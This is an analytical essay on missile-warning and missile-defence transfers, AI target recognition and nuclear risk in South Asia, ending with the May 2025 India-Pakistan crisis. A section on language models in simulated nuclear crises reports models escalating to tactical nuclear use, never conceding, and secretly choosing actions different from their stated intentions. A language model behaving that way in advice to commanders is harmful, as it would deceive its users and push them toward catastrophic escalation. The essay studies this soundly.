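On 3 October 2019 Vladimir Putin told a conference in Sochi that Russia was helping China build a missile-attack warning system, which he said only Russia and the United States then had. Dahlgren (2019) noted in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* that China already had several long-range radars but no national network. According to the magazine The Diplomat (2019), China had tried to build one in the 1980s but largely failed, and had begun again in the 2010s.

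Russian accounts differ on the scale of the help. The head of Vympel, a Russian company that designs warning systems, confirmed only that it was working on simulations. The Diplomat's sources in the Russian defence industry described a contract with Vympel worth about $60 million, and Felgenhauer reported that a contract of this value was for software. Two Russian military editors went further in TASS's *China’s new missile warning system to reduce probability of big war*, saying that Russia was transferring radar technology. One added that Russia was delivering some equipment, while China would probably build the satellites itself. Trenin (2019), in *How Cozy Is Russia and China’s Military Relationship?*, also expected Russia to help with satellites and data centres, but did not expect China to buy a complete system. The Russian researcher Stefanovich gave the lowest estimate, that the help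 at that stage was probably limited to consultancy.

Little information has emerged since. TASS reported some progress in 2020 but gave no completion date, according to The Diplomat's *Partners in Deterrence* (2025). China and Russia also held talks on missile defence in 2023 and 2024, but no public information shows whether they discussed the warning system.

More is known about China's own capability, although most of the detail comes from the US Department of Defense. The department assesses that China probably added two infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. It also reports that China has several large radars that can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away and can probably confirm the satellites' alerts. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. Launching before an attack landed would require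 such rapid firing. The department concludes that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", its term for a posture similar to launch on warning. The Edge Singapore reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the department's claims, did not address the details and accused the United States of seeking a pretext to upgrade its own nuclear forces.

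Outsiders can distinguish Russia's contribution to the hardware from China's fairly well. Baev (2026) finds in *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership*, a paper funded by the US European Command, that China's large radars do not resemble Russia's Voronezh type and that no advanced cooperation on warning is visible apart from limited joint missile-defence exercises. Russia is also an unlikely source of the satellites. In 2019 it had only three of ten planned warning satellites in orbit, and the US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* describes a decline in Russian space technology since then, while China's has grown quickly.

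Software contributions are harder to observe, because a radar looks the same whoever wrote its code. If the reported contract was real, Russia may have contributed simulations, methods for combining data, or rules for rejecting false alarms. One of the editors TASS interviewed praised the protection against false activation in Russia's control system and thought Russia could transfer it. This kind of help might be the part of the arrangement that most benefits other countries, but they cannot verify it.

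### Reassurance and launch on warning

The Russian commentators presented the transfer as good for peace. They argued that a government with good sensors is less likely to mistake a harmless event for an attack, and that an enemy that cannot achieve surprise has less reason to try a disarming strike. Felgenhauer, who is generally critical of the Kremlin, agreed that without warning systems Russia and the United States would be "blind nuclear powers", often tempted to fire by mistake. Trenin added that other nuclear powers would also feel safer if they believed China's sensors were reliable.

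But Trenin also saw that the system would let China adopt launch on warning. China used to store its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A false alarm could do little harm then, because crews had no armed missiles to fire. China has since raised its readiness. CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) cites a Swedish institute's estimate that about 24 Chinese warheads were mounted on missiles in 2024.

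The CGSR study, from an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, finds that the higher readiness is compatible with China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, because it allows a faster response to an enemy's first strike. But if China launched in response to a false alarm, it would unknowingly break that pledge.

Whether a state with missile warning would launch on warning depends largely on the weapons it has to protect. Silos stand at known positions, so a government that has put many missiles in them is under pressure to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. The Department of Defense believes that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not corroborate the number from commercial satellite images, though he notes that the Pentagon may have other intelligence. A government with mobile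 launchers can use the same warning to move them away and then wait. China has both silos and mobile launchers, so its leaders would not lose all their missiles by waiting.

Stefanovich set out a similar test in 2019. He wrote that a system that only informs China's leaders would be good for stability, but one that led China to reorganise its forces for preventive strikes, or that became part of a missile shield, would encourage an arms race. The evidence so far lies between these two cases. China appears to be preparing to fire quickly in retaliation, but CGSR finds no consistent sign that it is preparing to fire first.

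### How far to believe an alarm

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change a leader's mind. Let p be the probability, before the alarm, that an attack is under way in a given period. Let d be the chance that the sensor reports a real attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm when there is none. The probability that an alarm is real is then

P = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Take a sensor that detects 99 percent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. On a quiet day, p might be one in a million:

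0.000001 × 0.99 / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

The alarm is almost certainly false, although the sensor is very good, because real attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them. If each period is an hour, the sensor will give about nine false alarms a year.

Now suppose that a crisis has raised the leaders' estimate of p to 1 percent:

0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91, or 91%

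Although the sensor and the signal are unchanged, greater fear of an attack would lead many leaders to act on an alarm that everyone would previously have ignored. If they overestimate the danger, and the probability of an attack before the alarm, p, is really one in 10,000, the probability that the alarm is real is 9 percent.

The same sensor can also calm the crisis. If p is 1 percent and no alarm comes, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.01 percent. This calculation expresses the Russian commentators' argument in numbers. It applies in nearly every hour of a crisis because alarms are rare, but a single false alarm could outweigh all of that reassurance.

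A second sensor helps greatly if it fails for different reasons from the first. Sunlight on clouds may cause a false alarm in an infrared satellite but will not produce a radar echo. The table assumes that both sensors have the same error rates and both report an attack. The last column also assumes that whatever causes the first sensor's false alarms sets off the second half of the time.

| Probability of attack before the alarm | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors with shared errors |
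|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 95% |

Analysts disagree about whether China will use its two kinds of sensor in this way. Korda reads the Pentagon's account as a sign that China is developing a system like the American and Russian ones, in which radar confirms satellite detections. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, accept that China has the equipment but doubt that its procedures require separate confirmation. They found that Chinese military researchers prefer to merge data from many sensors, often with machine learning, into a single assessment. Merging reduces random errors and saves time, but it can also hide whether two independent sensors agreed or one faulty sensor dominated the result, which moves the system towards the last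 column of the table.

Richter and Tom cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, published in 2018. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom also report that a Chinese officer won official praise for removing security measures that slowed down command and control. But a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation, and Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should control nuclear decisions. Richter and Tom do not claim high confidence, since China's rules for nuclear use are secret and published research is an uncertain guide to them. Their concern still seems justified, because a person who sees only a merged verdict, with ten minutes left, has few ways to question it.

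### Full attacks and weakened ones

A missile defence that has little chance of stopping a full attack can still be useful against the smaller force left after a first strike. If the defence has an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all n warheads is 0.8ⁿ, which is 33 percent for five warheads and 3.5 percent for fifteen.

The number of interceptors sharpens the contrast. Suppose the defender has 20, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and can spread them evenly over the incoming warheads.

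| Warheads | Chance of stopping all, one interceptor each | Warheads expected to land, one interceptor each | Chance of stopping all with 20 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1 | 99% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 3 | 9% |
| 50 | About 1 in 70,000 | 10 | None, as 30 meet no interceptor |

Twenty interceptors could stop nearly all of five incoming warheads but would do little against fifty, so their value depends heavily on whether the defender has struck first and reduced the number of warheads the opponent can launch.

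Real defences would perform worse than those in the table. Interceptor failures are seldom independent, because a decoy that fools the radar affects every interceptor relying on it. The defender may not have time for four shots at one warhead. The retaliating side also chooses the targets. If the defender places four interceptors at each of five cities and all five surviving missiles head for the same city, at least one missile arrives unopposed.

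### India's shield

India ordered five regiments of the Russian S-400 in 2018, for about $5.4 billion, and had three in service by 2023. The S-400 was built mainly to shoot down aircraft. Felgenhauer says it has only a limited ability against ballistic missiles, and its makers give its range as about 60 kilometres against ballistic missiles and up to 400 kilometres against aircraft. A circle with a 60-kilometre radius covers about 0.3 percent of India, so even five such circles would protect less than 2 percent.

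The makers also state a maximum target speed of 4.8 kilometres per second. A missile fired from Islamabad at Delhi would arrive at about half that speed, but Pakistan's longest-range missile, the Shaheen-III, would arrive near the limit if fired over its full stated range of 2,750 kilometres. Baev cautions that in the war in Ukraine, Russian air and missile defences have failed to stop long-range strikes, some of which hit Russia's strategic warning radars.

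India's indigenous programme is aimed more directly at ballistic missiles. One type of interceptor is meant to hit them above the atmosphere and another inside it, and their main tracking radar, Swordfish, is derived from the Israeli Green Pine. In July 2024 India's defence ministry announced a successful test and said it had shown an ability to defend against missiles with a range of 5,000 kilometres. The interceptor took off four minutes after the target. If a missile were fired from Islamabad at Delhi, the same delay would leave about two and a half minutes before impact. The test was also easier than a real attack would be, because it involved only one target, launched by the same organisation that launched the interceptor.

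Clary and Narang estimate that perhaps five missiles would be left after a very successful Indian strike. If India's defences had an 80 percent chance of stopping each warhead, there would be a two in three chance that at least one got through. To be 90 percent sure of stopping all five, India would need about a 98 percent chance of stopping each one, and no public test record comes close to establishing that. The defences would make little difference against 50 missiles fired before an Indian strike.

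Pakistani planners still have to allow for improvements in India's missile defences. In August 2025 Narendra Modi announced Mission Sudarshan Chakra, a plan for a national shield by 2035. The obvious responses are more missiles and missiles that carry several warheads each.

### Transfers on offer and in service

Russia may also provide India with long-range warning. Indian newspapers reported in December 2024 that the two governments were in advanced talks on a Voronezh radar costing about $4 billion, probably to be built at Chitradurga in southern India. Its reported range of more than 8,000 kilometres can apply only to objects far out in space, since ballistic missiles stay below the horizon at such distances.

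The radar's location would matter more than its advertised range. Chitradurga is about 1,900 kilometres from the midpoint of the path between Islamabad and Delhi. At that distance, even allowing for the slight bending of radar waves in the air, the radar could detect only objects higher than roughly 200 kilometres. A missile on that path normally peaks at about 170 kilometres, so the radar would normally miss it. It would be much more useful for detecting Chinese missiles, and Pakistani missiles fired at the south of India. Pakistan would probably object to the purchase anyway, even though the radar would improve India's warning against China more than against Pakistan.

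China's reported transfers to Pakistan are at an earlier stage. In June 2025 Pakistan's government said China had offered it the HQ-19, a ballistic missile defence system, along with stealth fighters and radar aircraft. The Pentagon has described the HQ-19 as a defence against missiles with ranges of around 3,000 kilometres, which would include several of India's Agni missiles. The system would give some protection to Pakistan's command posts and missile bases, but it would do little to threaten India's deterrent, because Pakistan has no realistic way of first reducing India's larger and more dispersed force to a handful of missiles.

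Press reports have also linked Pakistan to the SLC-18, a Chinese radar that its makers market for tracking satellites in low orbits. Such a radar could track a ballistic missile above the atmosphere, but Pakistan might benefit more from using it to predict when Indian imaging satellites will pass overhead, so that launcher crews know when to stay under cover.

| System | Supplier and recipient | Status |
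|---|---|---|
| S-400 air defence | Russia to India | In service |
| Green Pine radar | Israel to India | In service |
| Voronezh warning radar | Russia to India | Reported talks |
| HQ-19 missile defence | China to Pakistan | Offered, according to Pakistan |
| SLC-18 radar | China to Pakistan | Reported |
| Help with a warning system | Russia to China | Announced by Putin; extent unknown |
| Warning data and a long-range radar | United States to Israel | In service |
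| Warning data on North Korean launches | United States to Japan and South Korea | In service |

American missile-warning data is the best-established transfer of this kind. American crews have run a long-range radar in Israel's Negev desert since 2008, and Israel also receives launch alerts from American satellites. In December 2023 the United States, Japan and South Korea began sharing data on North Korean missile launches in real time. The recipients do not need this data to decide on nuclear retaliation. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any, uses the alerts mainly for its interceptors and air-raid sirens.

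Hayes shows that American forces accept more false reports for regional warning than for warning of an attack on the United States. Regional missiles arrive quickly, and commanders prefer an alert that may be wrong to one that comes too late. An error usually does little harm. In April 2023 Japan told people on the northern island of Hokkaido to take shelter from a North Korean missile, and withdrew the warning within half an hour. If a nuclear-armed government had used an equally hasty alert to decide on retaliation, it might have had no chance to correct the error.

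## AI for image analysis and military decisions

Satellites, drones and radars collect far more data than analysts can examine by hand. AI can search images for launchers, combine reports from several sensors and suggest actions to commanders. It therefore affects detection, identification and decision-making in an attack or retaliation. Little public evidence exists about the AI that partner states have given India and Pakistan. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence of how officers respond to AI advice and what AI models recommend in a nuclear crisis.

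### What a partner hands over

A program that finds launchers in images is trained on labelled data, meaning pictures in which people have marked each object. Training adjusts a model, in effect a large file of numbers, until its output matches the labels. The recipient then needs computing power to run the model, connections to carry the results to command posts, and staff who know when to distrust those results.

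| Part of the transfer | What the recipient can copy or keep | What may stay with the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The whole file, if the supplier delivers it | The model itself, if it runs on the supplier's servers; later versions |
| Labelled data | Images and labels | The best images, which reveal how well the supplier's satellites see |
| Computing power | Processors it has bought | Data centres abroad; new chips, which export controls may block |
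| Integration into command systems | Connections already installed | Source code and the engineers who can change it |
| Staff training | Skills and manuals | Experienced instructors |

Labelled data are probably the most valuable part of what a partner supplies over time. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained their programs on pictures of 101 Chinese air-defence sites and 2,733 launch vehicles. A recipient that gets only a finished model cannot easily train it to recognise a new launcher. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that such software classifies only objects in its digital library.

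Retraining a foreign model on locally labelled images can also correct its mistakes. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a program that searched for excavators kept flagging ground graders, which look similar. After it was retrained with graders as a separate class, the share of its detections that were correct rose from 81 to 91 percent. Pakistani or Indian analysts could do the same with pictures of lorries if the supplier delivered the model in a form that allows retraining.

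Computing power determines how fast a recipient can search imagery for targets. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a system whose speed rises in proportion to the number of processors. The system took 12 hours to search high-resolution imagery of Crimea. Pakistan is about thirty times as large, so searching it at that speed would take two weeks. With a hundred times as many processors, the search would take less than four hours. Processors have become much faster since 2020, but a recipient that rents them abroad could still lose access in a crisis.

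Integration is slow even for a supplier's own forces. A US Air Force experiment comparing AI tools with human planners used unclassified substitutes for the real networks and data because certifying new software for the real ones might have taken months (Breaking Defense, 2026). Users also get little support. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that AI companies probably had at most one or two people on site to help daily users. The American company Anthropic learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. A supplier would probably know even less about how a foreign military used its model.

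### Fifty launchers among 100,000 vehicles

Suppose a country has 100,000 large vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. A program detects 95 percent of the launchers but also mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers (its false-positive rate). It will flag about 48 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles, so only one alarm in 22 is real. False alarms outnumber true ones because real targets are so rare. Missile warning has the same difficulty, which is known as the base-rate problem.

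| False-positive rate | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 100 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 48 | 10 | 83% |

Cannaday and colleagues searched 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for 16 air-defence sites. They calculated that a program with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors over just 10,000 square kilometres, because it has to classify millions of small overlapping squares. To reduce the errors, they also searched for parts of a site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles, and checked whether these lay close together. This cut the errors by more than 85 percent, and the program still found all 16 sites. A launcher parked under trees would be harder to find, because it lacks the fixed position and distinctive layout of an air-defence site.

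Human analysts can rule out false alarms, but checking them takes time. In an earlier study of the same coast, analysts needed an average of 42 minutes to check about 2,100 candidate sites. At that pace, they would need 21 minutes to check the alarms in the first row of the table. A launcher that drove off at 40 km/h as the satellite passed could be 14 kilometres away by the time they finished.

### Several sensors, and decoys

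Combining sensors lowers the false-positive rate but can cause a program to miss more launchers. Suppose the program also receives radar images, in which it detects 90 percent of launchers and again mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for launchers. The table assumes that the program detects or misses each launcher independently of the others.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Chance of flagging all 50 |
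|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 48 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Camera and radar agree, with independent errors | 43 | 10 | 0.04% |
| Camera and radar agree, but radar repeats a fifth of the camera's false alarms | 43 | 200 | 0.04% |
| Either camera or radar is enough | 50 | 1,990 | 78% |

A commander who wanted to destroy a few launchers would require both sensors to detect a target. Disarming the rival would mean finding nearly all of its launchers, so a commander with that aim would accept an alarm from either sensor. That would leave almost 2,000 false targets, far more than India has warheads. Checking each target again would reduce the number, but launchers can move in the meantime.

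Decoys make the base-rate problem worse because they are designed to cause errors. If the rival puts out 200 decoys and 80 percent of them fool the program, they add 160 false alarms. Even if the program wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of ordinary vehicles, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 83 to 22 percent. A second sensor helps less against decoys, since a good one has the right shape to fool a camera and enough metal to fool a radar.

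Defense One's *The Increasingly Automated Hunt for Mobile Missile Launchers* (2016), about an American project to automate the search, noted that launchers can also be hard to spot when disguised as lorries or shipping containers. Horowitz and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which an opponent designs an input that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence. An opponent may also corrupt the training data. A recipient that cannot inspect those data has to trust that the supplier kept them clean.

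### Speed, old data and shared mistakes

The clearest advantage of decision-support systems is speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the American Maven system let 20 people perform about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to reach them.

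Faster image analysis has limited value against a moving launcher. If software cuts the analysis of an image from 60 minutes to 5, a cruise missile still needs 28 minutes to fly 400 kilometres. By the time it arrives, a launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 1,500 square kilometres, down from 10,800. The attacker would still need another sighting to hit the launcher. Commanders could also use the 55 minutes saved to check whether the target is real.

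Old data are dangerous because a single map can show reports of very different ages. A launcher seen two minutes ago and another seen two hours ago may appear as identical symbols, although the second could have moved 80 kilometres since. The model also goes out of date when the rival introduces new vehicles or changes its routines. A recipient that has stopped getting updates might not notice this for some time, because the program would still assign high confidence to its answers.

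Allies that use the same model can make the same mistake. Suppose two intelligence services each have a 10 percent chance of mistaking a group of decoys for launchers. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 percent of the time. If both run the same model on similar images, the figure could be close to 10 percent, and the second service's agreement would add almost no evidence. A rival that found a decoy able to fool the model could use it against every state that had a copy. Sharing the original images as well as the conclusion reduces this risk, because the recipient can then examine the images independently.

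### How officers treat AI advice

Researchers worry about both automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice that deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification.

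Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American army academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most of the ten rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

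In the easier rounds with AI advice, the advice led cadets to switch to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Because the AI was right in about half of these trials, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was higher, at about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

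The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44–45 percent of trials. This finding is weaker than it looks because the number of trials matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count probably includes people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer. The comparison between the groups is also weakened because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

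*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Israeli researchers in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested people with more direct experience. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Co-author Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

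These experiments weaken the common claim that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But neither experiment placed participants under attack, and an organisation can make people defer to a machine when they would not choose to. Early reports about Israel's Lavender system in Gaza described operators who had only seconds to judge a target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders chose to accept. A supplier can increase or reduce deference through the training it gives and how much of the underlying evidence its software displays.

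### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can summarise intelligence and draft options for commanders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which five models acted for rival states during a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Two larger studies followed in 2026.

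In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

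| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. It reached all-out war twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one to represent accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing.

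Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Opposing models had come to predict restraint, and in one game Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. However, the games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the plots. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged aggression, and no humans played the same scenarios for comparison.

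*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models with simpler questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight American and Chinese models answered multiple-choice questions about what a named state should do. Each model answered every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. These responses were much more restrained than those in Payne's games, perhaps because a single question has no opponent, no history of bluffs and no defeat to avoid.

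The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Some of this variation came from the test, because the researchers allowed the models some randomness and reordered the options each time. But a commander who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

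The rate of nuclear options also varied with the state receiving the advice. Averaged across the models, it was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. India's rate was the third lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. If India and Pakistan bought the same model and asked it the same question, Pakistan would more often see a nuclear threat among the recommendations. Jensen and colleagues caution that Pakistan's higher rate may reflect its actual policy of threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

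Their study also has no human answers for comparison, and its fixed answer options sometimes fitted badly. When the researchers added "None of the above", models chose it in 19 percent of a small sample of escalation responses. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may be out of date. Both studies still give a recipient state good reason to test a foreign model repeatedly, in scenarios that name that state and its rival, before letting the model draft options.

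### What partners have supplied

Pakistan's air force set up its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC) in 2020, according to *China's invisible kill web*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune by an analyst at an Indian defence institute. The analyst expects AI to help Pakistan use data from satellites, radars and drones to strike faster, but does not claim that China built the centre.

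The claim that China supports CENTAIC comes from reports that South Asian Voices attributes to unnamed "Indian sources". The article says the centre could help Pakistan share data in real time and use AI-assisted targeting in a future conflict with India. The Takshashila Institution, which is also Indian, lists CENTAIC among Pakistan's own initiatives. The centre's existence is therefore much better established than China's role in it.

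In 2022 Pakistan's National University of Sciences and Technology opened the China-Pakistan Intelligent Systems Lab with a software institute from Guangzhou. According to a study by the Takshashila Institution, the lab works on drone control and on AI that recognises and locates objects. Such research could help find launchers, but it also has many civilian uses. Takshashila found no evidence of centres where Chinese and Pakistani analysts work together.

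Pakistan also flies Turkish drones, as The Tribune notes, and India flies Israeli Herons. These aircraft need software to navigate and process sensor data, but their sale does not show that Turkey or Israel also supplied models trained to recognise nuclear launchers. The Herons may still help India's AI, because years of their radar images would be excellent data for training its own model.

Allies have been more open about AI for hunting submarines. In December 2023 the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced that their forces would use common AI algorithms on systems including their P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from one another's listening buoys. If better software let each buoy detect signals 3 decibels fainter, it could cover about twice the area in open water. The announcement did not include India, which flies a version of the same aircraft. The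 three countries would gain more data for training the algorithms, but they would also share any blind spot in them.

### The MizarVision images

In June 2026 the Chinese company MizarVision published AI-labelled satellite images of Pakistani, rather than Indian, military sites and ships, according to the Indian news agency IANS, which was relaying a report in the Sunday Guardian. One image, taken on 15 April, showed a reinforced hangar under construction at the Nur Khan air base, next to where an Indian missile had hit. The report said the hangar could shelter two to four Chinese-designed fighters. Material dated 5 June showed a Pakistani Agosta-90B submarine beside its escorts in a Sri Lankan port.

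The submarine was tied up in a foreign harbour and visible from the quay, so the images do not support the report's claim that they had exposed its location and undermined its stealth. Software that labels a vessel at the surface is not evidence that AI can find one underwater. The hangar was a fixed target too, and a picture of an unfinished building cannot prove which aircraft will use it.

The images could still be of some use to India. The Agosta-90B is one of the older submarine types that may be able to carry the Babur-3 missile. If India used software to check every likely harbour each day, it could work out how many submarines it still had to find at sea.

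The Sunday Guardian called the publication a deliberate signal from Beijing that Pakistan has little privacy, arguing that Chinese censors would otherwise have removed it. It also mentioned competition within China's defence industry. A company could have published it simply to advertise its software. No public evidence shows why it was published. In either case, Pakistan cannot assume that a friendly government will stop its country's commercial firms from exposing Pakistani forces, and India can obtain such analysis without a partner state's help.

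### Does AI favour the hunter or the hider?

Those who expect AI to weaken deterrence point out that AI can combine weak clues that no analyst could connect. It might learn a launcher unit's habits from years of images or recognise a submarine from faint traces in several sensors. The American general Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* considers what AI-assisted research and development could make possible by the mid-2030s. The weaknesses of present detectors do not refute that argument, since AI might help to invent better sensors and faster missiles. Faster targeting would also leave a rival less time to decide, which could push it to delegate authority or fire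 early.

Those who disagree argue that the side hiding its weapons can use AI too. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, lists decoys, camouflage, tunnels, night movement and attacks on satellites as ways to protect mobile missiles. It adds that an attacker would have to find every submarine at once in a vast, noisy ocean. A launcher unit could run a detection model on pictures of its own vehicles and change their camouflage until the model no longer detected them, or use software to plan movements between satellite passes.

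AI may also slow a rush to judgement. Horowitz and colleagues expect well-designed automation to make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. For example, a system could flag that a report is two hours old, or that the rival moved its launchers in the same way during last year's exercise. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that good data and clear human judgement become more valuable as machines make prediction easier.

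The base-rate example supports the sceptics for now, but it also shows that a small improvement in detection could change the balance. If the hider has 50 launchers and the hunter has a 95 percent chance of detecting each one, the hunter has an 8 percent chance of detecting them all. If the chance of detecting each launcher rises to 99 percent, the chance of detecting them all rises to 61 percent. The hider could reduce that to 22 percent by having 150 launchers, but at considerable cost. Detection is also only the first step of a disarming strike.

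Horowitz (2026) argues that the less confident nuclear-armed states are in their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. Automation may also appeal to leaders who want their threats believed. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the public about a hypothetical future Russian invasion of Estonia, varying the kind of nuclear threat Russia made. They found some evidence that threats backed by automated launch systems were more credible or effective than other explicit nuclear threats, but the results were not consistent across the tests.

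Pakistan has less territory in which to hide its launchers, and India is improving its sensors, so Pakistan has more reason than India to doubt that its launchers would survive a first strike. If a partner gave India better image-analysis software, Pakistan might automate part of its nuclear command, even if the software could not find enough launchers for a disarming strike.

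## Live intelligence from a partner during a conflict

A partner's sensors are most useful to a recipient that is already fighting. India says that China passed live intelligence to Pakistan in May 2025, when India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with missiles, aircraft and drones for four days. Pakistan denies this. Ukraine's war with Russia, which has a far larger nuclear arsenal than India or Pakistan, offers a comparison. Ukraine receives Western intelligence and has attacked Russian missile-warning radars and nuclear-capable bombers.

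### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) counts the conflict that followed as the sixth militarised crisis between the two countries since their 1998 nuclear tests.

| Date | Main events |
|---|---|
| 7 May | India launches Operation Sindoor against nine sites that it calls terrorist infrastructure; Pakistan shoots down Indian aircraft |
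| 8–9 May | Both sides send drones; India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars |
| 10 May | India strikes air bases, including Nur Khan near the capital; Pakistan strikes Indian bases; a ceasefire begins that afternoon |

India and Pakistan still disagree about the results. Pakistan first claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft and later seven, denied losing any of its own, and said it had hit 26 Indian targets, according to Dawn's *Report submitted to US Congress mentions Pakistan’s ‘military success’ over India* (2025). India has admitted losing aircraft but has not said how many. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), Christopher Clary warned that the crisis had produced unprecedented amounts of false information.

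India and Pakistan also disagree about how the fighting ended. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire, and Pakistan credits American mediation. According to The Pioneer's *China used Pakistan during Operation Sindoor*, India maintains that its attacks on 10 May forced Pakistan to plead for an end to the fighting.

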